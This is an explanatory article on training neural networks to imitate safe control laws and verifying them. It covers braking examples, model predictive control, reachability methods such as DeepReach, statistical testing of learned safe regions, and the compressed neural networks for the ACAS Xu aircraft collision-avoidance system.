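# Neural networks that imitate safe control laws, and how they are verified

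## Safe control laws, and why a network is trained to imitate them

A control law is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into its next command, usually many times a second. Thermostats use very simple ones, while aircraft collision-avoidance systems, chemical reactors, cruise control, power grids and insulin pumps use more elaborate ones. Each of these more elaborate systems has situations that must never happen, such as two aircraft colliding or a reactor exceeding its temperature limit. A safe control law prevents them from every starting point within a known range. Engineers can compute such laws for quite a few systems, but the result is often too large to store on board or too slow to evaluate between commands. One solution is to train a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, to reproduce the law's commands, and then use the network to control the machine. The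 network is fast and takes little memory, but it only approximates the law, so someone has to verify separately that the machine is still safe.

### States, actions and the safe region

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, the state can be the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The action is the braking a, here anything from 0 to 5 m/s² (at 5 m/s² the car loses 5 m/s of speed every second). The dynamics give the next state from the present state and action. Over a tenth of a second, the speed falls by 0.1a and the distance by 0.1v − 0.005a. The constraint is that d must never drop below zero.

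A car can satisfy that constraint now and still be unable to avoid a collision. From speed v, braking at a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 25 m/s with these brakes that is 62.5 m, so a car travelling at that speed will hit an obstacle 50 m away. Derajić (2026) uses a similar example, with a robot and a wall, in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. He distinguishes the constraint set, which contains all states that violate nothing now, from the maximal safe set, which contains the states from which some course of action avoids a violation forever. For the car, the maximal safe set contains every state with v² ≤ 2 × 5 × d. At 50 m, the maximum safe speed is the square root of 500, or 22.4 m/s (about 80 km/h).

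More generally, a safe region is any set of allowed states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The largest such set is called the maximal safe set, or viability kernel. A designer may choose a smaller one, such as the region computed by assuming that the brakes manage only 3 m/s² when they can do more. A safe control law gives, for each state in the safe region, an action that keeps the system there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a similar definition, calling a law safe if trajectories under it never leave some nonempty set of allowed states. Safety is therefore always relative to a region, and a law that is safe on one region may be unsafe on a larger one.

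The range of safe actions depends on the car's distance and speed. At 50 m and 10 m/s, the car needs only 10 m to stop, so it can coast, brake lightly or brake hard and still be in the safe region a tenth of a second later. At 50 m and 22.4 m/s, only full braking keeps it there. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) describes this using the set of all state–action pairs whose next state lies in the viability kernel. For the car, this set includes every braking level over most of the region, but only full braking at the edge. A network that copies the law can therefore make large errors in most states and still be safe, but there are a few states where it can make almost no error.

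### Where the reference actions come from

The network reproduces the actions of a controller called the reference controller. For the car, this could be a formula that applies full braking once v² reaches 10d. Most systems for which training a network is worthwhile have no such formula, so engineers compute the control law numerically.

Dynamic programming does this by working backwards. For each point on a grid of states, it records in a table the best action, given the values already recorded for the states that can follow. One family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems takes its advisories from such tables. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the method requires a full model of the system and scales badly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables give a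 table of 10,000 entries. Six variables give a trillion entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

A similar backward computation can produce the safe region itself. For every grid point, it calculates how close the system would come to a violation under the best possible control. The result is negative where a violation is unavoidable, so an action is safe if it keeps this number from turning negative. According to Derajić, such grid solvers usually handle at most five or six state variables and take seconds to minutes. Each solution also holds only for the obstacles it was computed with, so a robot that detects a new obstacle would have to compute a new solution.

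Model predictive control (MPC) needs no table. At every time step it uses a model to optimise a short plan of future actions subject to the constraints, applies only the first action, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. A plan can satisfy every constraint and still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle, travelling at 22.4 m/s, and plans one second ahead. A plan without braking covers 22 m and breaks no constraint, but it ends 28 m from the obstacle, where the car can no longer stop in time. The usual solution is to require the last planned state to lie in a safe region. MPC can then be a safe control law under conditions given in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025): the model must match the real system perfectly, the optimisation must have a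 solution at the start, and the designer must have chosen the objective function properly.

The drawback of MPC is its computation time. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, measured it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod hanging from a motor-driven rotating arm, which the controller must swing upright and balance. Although the system has just four state variables, their MPC took 114 milliseconds per decision on average and 733 in the worst case. Since a controller has to deliver every command on time, the worst case limits it to 1.36 commands a second. A network that imitates this MPC never took more than a millisecond on a modest graphics chip, which allows about 1,000 commands a second. On an ordinary processor, it managed 95 a second.

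For linear systems, one can solve the MPC problem for all states in advance and store the answers, an approach called explicit MPC. But *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) notes that the stored law divides the states into regions whose number can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the stored laws outgrow the memory of embedded controllers or become too slow to search. A network isn't always needed, because according to the same review, good solvers already handle large problems in real time for linear models with quadratic costs. The case for imitation is strongest for nonlinear systems, fast systems and cheap hardware.

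### What the network computes, and how training sets it

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple function φ to every entry of the result:

output of the layer = φ(Wz + b)

In a ReLU network φ(a) = max(0, a), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The last layer usually leaves φ out. For the car, the first layer receives d and v, and the last layer outputs the braking as a single number. Every step is linear apart from the kink in φ at zero, so the braking plotted against d and v is a surface of flat pieces joined along creases. The network performs the same number of operations in every state. It is a prediction-type function, meaning a fixed function that maps an input to an estimated output in one pass. Here the input is a state and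 the output is an estimate of the reference controller's action. The pendulum network of De Baecke and colleagues has three inner layers of 512 units each, with a smooth φ in place of the ReLU, and about 530,000 weights and biases, which take up about 2 megabytes.

To obtain training data, engineers run the reference controller offline on a large number of states x₁, …, x_N and record the action uᵢ for each. Training then looks for weights that make the average loss small:

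L = (1/N) × Σ (network(xᵢ) − uᵢ)²

An algorithm calculates how L would change with each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the result is the network controller. The difference between its action and the reference controller's action in the same state is the approximation error. Engineers usually estimate this error on states not used in training.

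This loss is a poor measure of safety. It gives the same penalty for braking 0.1 m/s² too hard as for braking 0.1 m/s² too softly, although only braking too softly hits the obstacle. It also averages conflicting examples. De Baecke and colleagues point out that an MPC optimiser can return different solutions for the same state, and that squared-error training then produces an output between them that matches neither. If half the training examples swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the average goes straight ahead. Reference laws also often switch abruptly. A car that coasts up to the edge of the safe region and then brakes fully jumps from 0 to 5 m/s², while a ReLU network is continuous and has to pass through every value in between. Its largest errors are therefore near the edge, where the car has the least margin for error. The pendulum's time-optimal law switches in a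 similar way, and copying it faithfully required dense data around the switching points.

Other networks in control engineering do different jobs. Some model the physical system by predicting the next state from a state and an action, and an optimiser uses the predictions to plan. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues leave these out of their review because their purpose is a more accurate model rather than a faster controller. Others interpret sensor data, for example by estimating the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. The control law acts only after that estimate is available, so Derajić treats perception as an upstream component. A network trained by reinforcement learning does output actions, but it has no reference controller to imitate. Reiter and colleagues describe its training as a process that improves the policy step by step from the costs observed while it interacts with its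 environment. An imitating network has a recorded correct action for each training state, and its designers can run the reference controller to get one for any other state. Verification can therefore use the difference between the network's action and the correct one, a measure that isn't available for a policy learned from costs alone.

### Two per cent too soft

Suppose a trained network matches the reference controller exactly in 99% of the test states. In the remaining 1%, near the edge of the safe region, it brakes at 4.9 m/s² where the reference controller brakes at 5 m/s². The error is 2% in those states and averages 0.02% over the test set, which almost anyone would call an excellent fit.

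From 50 m away at 22.4 m/s, the car now needs 500/9.8 = 51 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at a little over 3 m/s.

The designer can remedy this by adding a margin, computing the safe region as if the brakes managed only 4.9 m/s². The speed limit at 50 m then falls to the square root of 490, or 22.1 m/s. The reference controller still commands 5 m/s² near the edge, so the car stops in time even if the network brakes up to 2% less hard. The margin lowers the speed limit by about 1%, because the limit is proportional to the square root of the braking. Robust MPC, a version of MPC that plans for bounded disturbances, generalizes this idea.

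A margin like this lowers the speed limit slightly, but it works only if the error is at most 2% in every state of the safe region. The test measured just the average error. If the network brakes at 4 m/s² in some range of states, a car that enters that range at the new, lower limit needs 61 m to stop, and the margin helps very little.

### The verification gap

The verification gap is the difference between what training and testing show about a network and what a safety claim requires. The claim is usually closed-loop safety, meaning that the network and the physical system, running together, never reach an unsafe state. A good test result doesn't establish this for four reasons: the tests may miss some states, errors can build up over successive decisions, the model may differ from the real system, and the running code may differ from the analysed network.

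Alsmeier and colleagues prove that for any finite set of training examples, there is a network that fits them to any desired accuracy. They add that a close fit on those examples does not guarantee one at other states. Random testing needs many samples to find rare dangerous states. If one state in 100,000 is dangerous and an engineer tests 10,000 states at random, the chance of missing every dangerous state is about 90%. Conclusions about the states between samples require some further fact about the network and the reference law, such as a limit on how quickly their outputs can change from one state to the next.

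A network's errors can build up because each output helps to determine the next input. A statement such as "in these states the network brakes at 4.9 m/s² or harder" is a single-decision property, meaning that it covers only one output at a time. In the earlier example, the car starts at the edge with the original limit of 22.4 m/s and the soft brakes. After a tenth of a second it is 4 cm short of the distance it needs, even if it brakes perfectly from then on. After a second it is 40 cm short and outside the safe region, where the reference controller has no safe action and the training data can hold no useful example.

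Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in operation can exceed the error on the training distribution by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and the system damps out disturbances by itself. The result assumes that the learner sees only the expert's own runs, doesn't know the dynamics, and returns a smooth policy without elaborate randomness. They also show that sufficiently spread-out data removes the problem. The first two assumptions usually don't hold when a network imitates a computed control law, because its designers have a model of the system and can compute the reference controller's action in any state, including states that an earlier version of the network drifted into. The standard procedure for this is DAgger (dataset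 aggregation). The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about how training data is gathered, and it doesn't show that imitation of a computed law must fail.

Simulating complete runs catches some of the errors that single-state tests miss, if one compares the runs individually. De Baecke and colleagues started their pendulum from 1,000 random states. The MPC brought it upright in time in 95.8% of runs and the network in 95.7%, but the two often failed in different runs. In 43 runs the MPC succeeded and the network failed, and in 42 the network succeeded and the MPC failed. A late swing-up is harmless, but if failure meant a collision, those 43 runs would matter more than the similar success rates.

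**The model may differ from the real system.** The car example so far assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4.5 m/s², the car needs 55.6 m to stop from 22.4 m/s, so the reference controller would hit the obstacle, and so would a network that copied it perfectly. This part of the gap exists before anyone trains a network. On the physical pendulum, the network's swing-up closely followed the simulated one, but the command oscillated rapidly near the upright position, which De Baecke and colleagues attribute to sensor noise and remaining differences between the model and the machine. They also varied the simulated pendulum's physical parameters by up to 50% in either direction and found that adding a simple correcting controller alongside the network made the system more robust overall. These tests are useful, but a safety claim would also need a bound on how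 far the model can differ from the real system.

**Code that differs from the analysed network.** A proof about a network normally treats its weights and sums as exact, but the computer on board rounds at nearly every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether this can make a proof false in practice, using image classifiers and a formally verified program that certifies when no small change to an image can alter the network's answer. For normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only for changes of around a millionth or less, far below any size of interest. Murray also altered the weights of a digit-recognition network to inflate the rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual size of change, but at least 24 of those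 certificates were false. Rounding is probably the smallest of the four parts for ordinary networks, but an analysis in exact arithmetic gives practically the same result for the altered network as for the original.

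## Learning safe actions from a computed safe region

When a system has no formula for its safe region, a computer can find the region by checking every state on a grid. A network can then learn from the result either a safe action for each state or a safety value, a number that measures how far the state is from being unsafe. A controller that uses safety values compares the available actions and takes one that leads to a state with a good value.

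### Finding the safe region on a grid

The computation starts with all allowed states and deletes every state from which all actions lead out of the set. These deletions can leave other states with no action that stays in the set, so the computer goes through the set again. It stops when a pass deletes nothing, and the states that remain form the viability kernel.

A coarse model of the car shows how this works. Let the distance be a whole number of cells from 0 to 9 and the speed a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 50 states. In each step the car either keeps its speed or lowers it by one, and then moves forward by the new speed. At speed 4 and distance 2, even braking carries the car three cells forward and into the obstacle, so the first pass deletes that state. At speed 4 and distance 5, braking leads to speed 3 and distance 2, a state that the second pass deletes. The third pass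 then deletes the state at speed 4 and distance 5.

| Speed | Distances deleted in pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Safe distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 or more |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 or more |
| 0 or 1 | none | none | none | all |

The fourth pass deletes nothing, and 40 states remain. For each one, the computer stores the actions that lead to another remaining state. At speed 3 and distance 3, the only such action is braking, while at distance 6 the car may also keep its speed. If wind or another vehicle can disturb the system, a state is kept only if at least one action leads to a remaining state under every possible disturbance.

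Each pass visits every state, so computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the size of a stored table does. In *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018) timed a grid method of this kind with 121 points per variable. It took 20 seconds for a system with two variables and three days for one with four. The larger grid has 14,641 times as many points, and the computation took about 13,000 times as long. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of points, six variables would take about 120 years.

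### A safety function for chaotic systems

A group at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid uses a similar computation to keep chaotic systems inside a region. Some systems behave chaotically for a while and then settle down or escape. This can be a disadvantage, for example in some energy harvesters, which extract more power when they vibrate chaotically.

The group's standard example is the tent map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 3x if x is at most 0.5 and into 3(1 − x) otherwise. The map sends any x between 1/3 and 2/3 above 1, out of the interval. Random disturbances of up to 0.05 also act at every step, yet corrections of at most 0.035 can keep x inside forever for some starting values. The corrections can be smaller than the disturbances because the controller acts after measuring where the disturbance put x, and only has to move x to a nearby safe piece of the interval.

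The safety function U(q) is the smallest limit on the corrections that still lets the controller confine the trajectory from state q. The computation sets U to zero everywhere and then repeats this update on a grid:

new U(q) = max over disturbances ξ of [ min over next states q′ of max( |f(q, ξ) − q′|, U(q′) ) ]

Here f(q, ξ) is where the system lands before the correction. The innermost part is the larger of the correction needed to reach q′ and the largest correction needed after that. The controller chooses the q′ that minimizes this value, and the calculation assumes the worst disturbance. The safety function gives the safe set for every control limit u, which is the set of states with U(q) ≤ u, whereas deleting states tests only one limit at a time.

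Valle, Capeans and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Control of Chaos*, trained a transformer, a type of network designed for sequences, to predict U. The transformer takes one state and up to 2,000 points recorded from the uncontrolled system, so it doesn't need the system's equations. They generated random one-dimensional maps, computed the safety functions on a grid, and trained the network on about 26 million samples. An underestimate of U can let the trajectory escape, so the loss penalized underestimates ten times as heavily as overestimates.

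On 1,500 safety functions of random maps, the mean squared error was 0.000214 with 2,000 recorded points and 0.00132 with 50. The lower value corresponds to a typical error of about 0.015, which is large compared with a control limit such as 0.035. The grid method took 0.75 seconds per safety function, the most accurate network took 3.84 seconds, and the networks that read 500 points or fewer took between 0.62 and 0.68 seconds, so there was hardly any gain in speed. These measurements don't fit the paper's conclusion that the method drastically reduces computing time. *From Basins to safe sets* (Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2026) describes the prediction times as similar to the classical ones and gives the use of recorded trajectories as the main advantage. A real gain in speed could come with more variables, where the grid becomes too large, but it lists that extension as an open problem.

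In *Controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz system with machine learning* (Valle, Capeans and colleagues, 2025), the group also tried the network on the Lorenz system, a three-equation model of convection in the atmosphere. They reduced the system to one dimension by recording a single coordinate each time the trajectory crossed a plane. At each of two noise levels, the network's safety function kept a trajectory in the chaotic region for 100 iterations, although it needed larger corrections than the classical safety function.

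Neither experiment proves that a trajectory starting in the predicted safe set stays there. In both, the network marked some states as safe that need more control than it predicted. These errors are hard to avoid because, at low control limits, the true safe set breaks into many small pieces that the recorded points often miss. The safety function is also harder to learn than the system's next state. *On the Generalisation of Koopman Representations for Chaotic System Control* (2025) explains that predicting the next state is a local task, while the safety function depends on the whole future of the trajectory. Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán conclude that classical methods remain essential for rigorous guarantees.

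### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and its neural versions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety value in continuous time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, counted as negative once the system has failed. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l the system reaches between time t and a final time T, when the controller acts to keep that minimum as large as possible and any disturbance acts to make it as small as possible. A state is safe up to time T if its value is positive. For the car, with enough time to stop, V = d − v²/10, which is the distance remaining after full braking. At d = 50 m and v = 20 m/s, V is 10 m.

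The value function satisfies an equation that a grid solver works through backwards from time T, where V = l:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over actions a of ∇V · f(x, a), l(x) − V } = 0

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V contains the slopes of V in each state variable. The equation means that either the closest approach is happening now, so that V = l, or the value stays constant along the best path. (With a disturbance, the first term also includes a minimum over disturbances.) The safe action maximizes ∇V · f. For the car, this product is −v + va/5, so full braking keeps the value constant and softer braking makes it fall, which is safe only away from the edge of the safe region.

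Rubies-Royo and colleagues replaced the stored value function with classifiers. In many mechanical systems the rate of change is linear in the action, so the best action is always an extreme one, such as full left or full right. A classifier then only has to choose between two options for each component of the action. Working backwards in time, the method samples states, simulates both extremes using the classifiers already trained for later times, and trains new classifiers on the better choices. This took 30 minutes instead of three days for the four-variable system, but ten minutes instead of 20 seconds for the two-variable system.

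Without disturbances, every state from which the learned controller succeeds provably belongs to the true safe set, because the best controller succeeds wherever any other controller does. Using this result requires simulating the learned controller from each state of interest. The guarantee no longer holds when the worst disturbance also has to be learned, because the learned disturbance may be milder than the true worst case.

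*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network to output V itself, without a table of correct values. The training loss measures how badly the network violates the equation above at randomly chosen states. Training starts at time T and gradually extends to earlier times. The network uses sine functions instead of ReLUs because the method needs accurate slopes, and a ReLU network's slopes are constant on each flat piece. On a three-variable collision problem with a known answer, the learned unsafe region was wrong by 0.43% in volume. DeepReach also handled a nine-variable problem with three vehicles after 20 hours of training. It found states in which a pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other, which separate calculations for each pair of vehicles miss. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes a safety guarantee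 difficult.

Those errors can be large even when the training loss is small. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, found that plain DeepReach gave a physically impossible value function for a drone that only moves up and down. To correct this, they run MPC from a sample of states, record how close each run comes to failure, and train the network to match these values and satisfy the equation. They then test the learned region statistically and shrink it until it passes. The table gives the share of all states that each method could certify as safe this way.

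| System | State variables | Plain DeepReach | Trained on MPC values only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus 1 fixed parameter | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Model race car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% |

For the drone, a grid solver computes the true figure as 26.2%, so the combined method certifies nearly all of the safe region. On the race car, the network takes about 2 milliseconds to compute each action, while the MPC takes 39. At high speed, the network is also safe from 76.9% of starting states, compared with 69.4% for the MPC that helped train it.

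### Testing the learned region on sampled runs

The statistical test comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. It draws N random states from the region that the network considers safe, simulates the learned controller from each, and counts the failures k. The unsafe share of the region is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

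Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the unsafe share were exactly ε. With no failures it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. To claim that 99.9% of states are safe with 99.9% confidence, one therefore needs 6,905 runs without a failure. Raising the confidence until β is only 10⁻¹⁶, the level Feng and colleagues use, takes about 37,000 runs.

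If the region fails the test, the designer can keep only the states whose predicted value exceeds a positive threshold. The designer can also accept a weaker claim to get a larger region. In Lin and Bansal's three-vehicle example, lowering the claimed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified region from 56% to 81% of all states.

The 99.9% confidence accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. If a region is more than 0.1% unsafe, a test of 6,905 runs has at most a one in a thousand chance of wrongly passing it. The 99.9% of states is a share of the region, measured by the distribution from which the test draws its states. It isn't the probability of safety from any particular state, or in an hour of driving, because a working system doesn't visit states at random.

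This matters most for a safety filter, which lets another controller drive and takes over at the edge of the safe region. Suppose a network always brakes at 4.995 m/s² where the car needs 5. It fails from only 0.05% of the car's safe states, so with enough runs it would pass the test. But those states all lie along the edge, so if the filter takes over exactly there, the car hits the obstacle every time, at 0.7 m/s. Another network that fails from 0.05% of the safe states could have a small patch of states where it doesn't brake at all.

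The guarantee also applies only to the conditions and time span that were simulated. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. In the four problems of Feng and colleagues, the time horizon is between 1 and 1.2 seconds, so the system can avoid failure from a certified state for about a second. That may be enough for an agile drone, but a car travelling at 22 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away would pass such a test without braking.

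Feng and colleagues also tested their race-car network as a filter for another controller, a network trained to imitate an MPC expert. Runs lasted up to 25 seconds and all started inside the certified region. Without the filter, the imitating network crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it never crashed and covered 187 m on average. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but by the formula above, 30 runs without a crash only rule out crash rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

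More recent work applies the statistics to the whole controlled system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara and Yang, 2025) calibrates the point at which a filter switches to the learned safe controller, and derives the guarantee for the combined system. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates predicted sets of states on complete trajectories. Each trajectory gets a single score, so longer trajectories don't require more scores. But changing the controller changes the distribution of trajectories, so the original calibration no longer applies as it stands.

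The number of state variables doesn't appear in Lin and Bansal's formula, which is why the test works for 40 variables when a grid fails at six. It can do this only because it promises less. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that an estimate can miss a thin, distant part of the set of reachable states and still satisfy a bound on probability. They prove that finding every part of the set to within a distance r can take at least

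(e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ × ln(1/(2δ))

random samples, where n is the number of variables, R the size of the starting set, T the time horizon, L a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, and δ the accepted probability of failure. With LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 570 samples for two variables, 20 million for six and 49 billion for nine. The bound describes the worst system in a broad class, so a particular system may need far fewer. Still, a guarantee for every state can't in general come from random sampling alone. It takes further knowledge of the system, as in barrier certificates or in methods that propagate whole sets of states through the network.

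### Where the safe action jumps

Extreme actions create a problem for any network that outputs the action directly. Suppose the reference controller accelerates at 5 m/s² to the left on one side of a line and at 5 m/s² to the right on the other. A continuous network has a single output on the line itself, and that output differs from at least one of these two actions by 5 m/s² or more. So on at least one side, the error close to the line stays at about 5 m/s² or more no matter how large the network is or how long it trains, and better training only narrows the strip where the error is large.

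Sometimes the designer can avoid the jump by choosing a different reference controller. If the car brakes at v²/(2d) from the start, it is just as safe and never jumps from coasting to full braking. From 50 m away, it would brake at 1 m/s² if its speed were 10 m/s, and at 5 m/s² if its speed were 22.4 m/s. Rubies-Royo and colleagues note that extreme actions are necessary only at the edge of the safe region, and that many physical systems work better with smooth commands.

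In other cases every safe controller has a jump. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m from a wide obstacle. It would need 40 m to stop, so suppose it keeps its speed and steers. It can move 5.6 m sideways in the 1.5 seconds before it reaches the obstacle. If it starts in line with the obstacle's middle, it must move 5 m to clear either side, so it can go either way. If it starts 1 m left of the middle, it needs 4 m to pass on the left and 6 m to pass on the right, so it must go left. Likewise, it must go right if it starts 1 m right of the middle.

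When a continuous neural network steers the car, the car's final sideways position changes continuously with its starting position. If the car passes the obstacle on the left from one start and on the right from another, some start in between leads it into the middle of the obstacle, even though a safe action was available from that start. More training data cannot prevent this. If the network's output changes steeply, the band of starting positions that lead to a collision can be very thin, and a test on random states may miss it or accept it as part of the permitted 0.1%.

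The classifiers and DeepReach avoid the problem because their commands come from a comparison. DeepReach's network is continuous, but the controller uses only the sign of a slope to select full left or full right, so it practically never steers straight ahead. An error in the network shifts the line at which the controller switches sides, but a small shift does little harm here because the car has about 0.6 m to spare on both sides near the middle. Sensor noise can still make the command alternate between left and right, so that the car goes roughly straight. To prevent that, the controller has to store the side it selected. The designer could also shrink the safe region so that the car always starts braking while it can still stop. The controller then doesn't need to select a side, but the car slows down earlier.

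## Aircraft collision avoidance: replacing a table with networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment now mandatory on large airliners. NASA flew ACAS Xu successfully in 2014. The system is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It looks up its decisions in a table that is too large for certified aircraft computers. The small networks that imitate this table have become a standard test case for programs that prove facts about neural networks.

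### How the table selects a turn

The state consists of seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The others are a weak left or right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn, at 3 degrees per second.

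For every state s and advisory a, the table holds a cost Q(s, a). Dynamic programming computes these costs backwards from a model that gives the probability P of each next state:

Q(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

A near-collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one. The system issues the advisory with the lowest penalty. (Some of the papers reverse the sign and select the highest score.) This makes near-collisions rare but doesn't rule them out, so the table isn't a safe control law in the strict sense. It allows about 1.5 near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, and a perfect copy would do the same.

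The network has to reproduce the costs of all five advisories because the system doesn't know the exact state. For each advisory, the system averages the costs across several possible states, weighted by probability, and it chooses the advisory with the lowest average. If there is more than one intruder, it also combines the costs for the different intruders.

The table contains 600 million costs for 120 million states. Engineers had already made it 180 times smaller than the original, which took hundreds of gigabytes, by removing states where the costs vary smoothly. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that older avionics have no formal storage limit, but anything below 120 MB would fit. Newer hardware can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying it for aircraft is slow and expensive.

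### A loss that protects the ranking

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first network version and compared it with shrinking the table by merging parts that are similar or mirror images of each other. The smallest merged table still took 173 MB. The network version is a single ReLU network with six inner layers and about 600,000 weights, and it needs a thousandth of the original table's storage.

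Ordinary squared-error training produced accurate costs but often the wrong advisory, because the two lowest costs are close together in many states. Suppose the table gives 10.0 for a left turn and 10.5 for a right turn. If the network outputs 10.3 and 10.2, it has switched the advisory. If it outputs 9.7 and 10.8, the errors are just as large, but the advisory is still correct. The asymmetric loss therefore multiplies each squared error by a weight:

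- 1 if the error favours the table's advisory
- c, a number above 1, if the network underestimates the cost of one of the other four advisories
- 4c if the network overestimates the cost of the table's advisory

The factor of four compensates for each state having one best advisory and four others. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error. It disagreed with the table in about 2% of all states, or 2.4 million states.

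In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table, and it also gave fewer alerts. The network can do better than the table it imitates because the table uses the costs of the nearest grid point, while the network's outputs vary smoothly between grid points. In one encounter, this made the network alert earlier, and the aircraft avoided a near-collision that occurred with the table. But Julian and colleagues caution that their encounters were mostly near misses, so the reduction in alerts may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

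### From one network to 45

The single network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, which is a problem because the system may have to evaluate several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders within one second. In 2018, Julian and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Only one of the 45 networks runs for any given state. Each network takes the five remaining state variables as inputs and has five outputs.

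The networks in that paper have six layers of 45 neurons. The set that verification researchers use has six layers of 50, as described by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. Each of these has 13,305 weights and biases, so all 45 together have about 599,000. They need as much storage as the single large network, but far less arithmetic per decision. Published sizes for the table and the networks differ because they refer to different versions:

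| Version | Size |
|---|---|
| Table as computed | hundreds of GB |
| Reduced table | over 2 GB in memory, 3.23 GB as a file |
| Single network | 2.4 MB in memory, 5 MB as a text file |
| All 45 networks | under 3 MB |

The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the original table. The results below are from 10 million simulated encounters. A reversal is a change in the direction of the turn the system advises.

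| Controller | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump from the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| After also training with run-time costs | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The jump came from a penalty on "clear of conflict" that keeps the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly at the edge of this set of states, and fitting the jump made the networks less accurate in other states too. Because a short formula identifies the states where it applies, Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output instead.

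The other problem was a side effect of the asymmetric loss. The system adds small costs at run time, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the second-best, so these small costs no longer changed the advisory when they should have. Julian and colleagues solved this by adding the run-time costs before determining which advisory the loss should protect. The final networks had about 1% fewer near-collisions than the table, a difference too small to show that they are safer. They also ran slightly faster than a table lookup.

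### Checking one decision for a whole range of states

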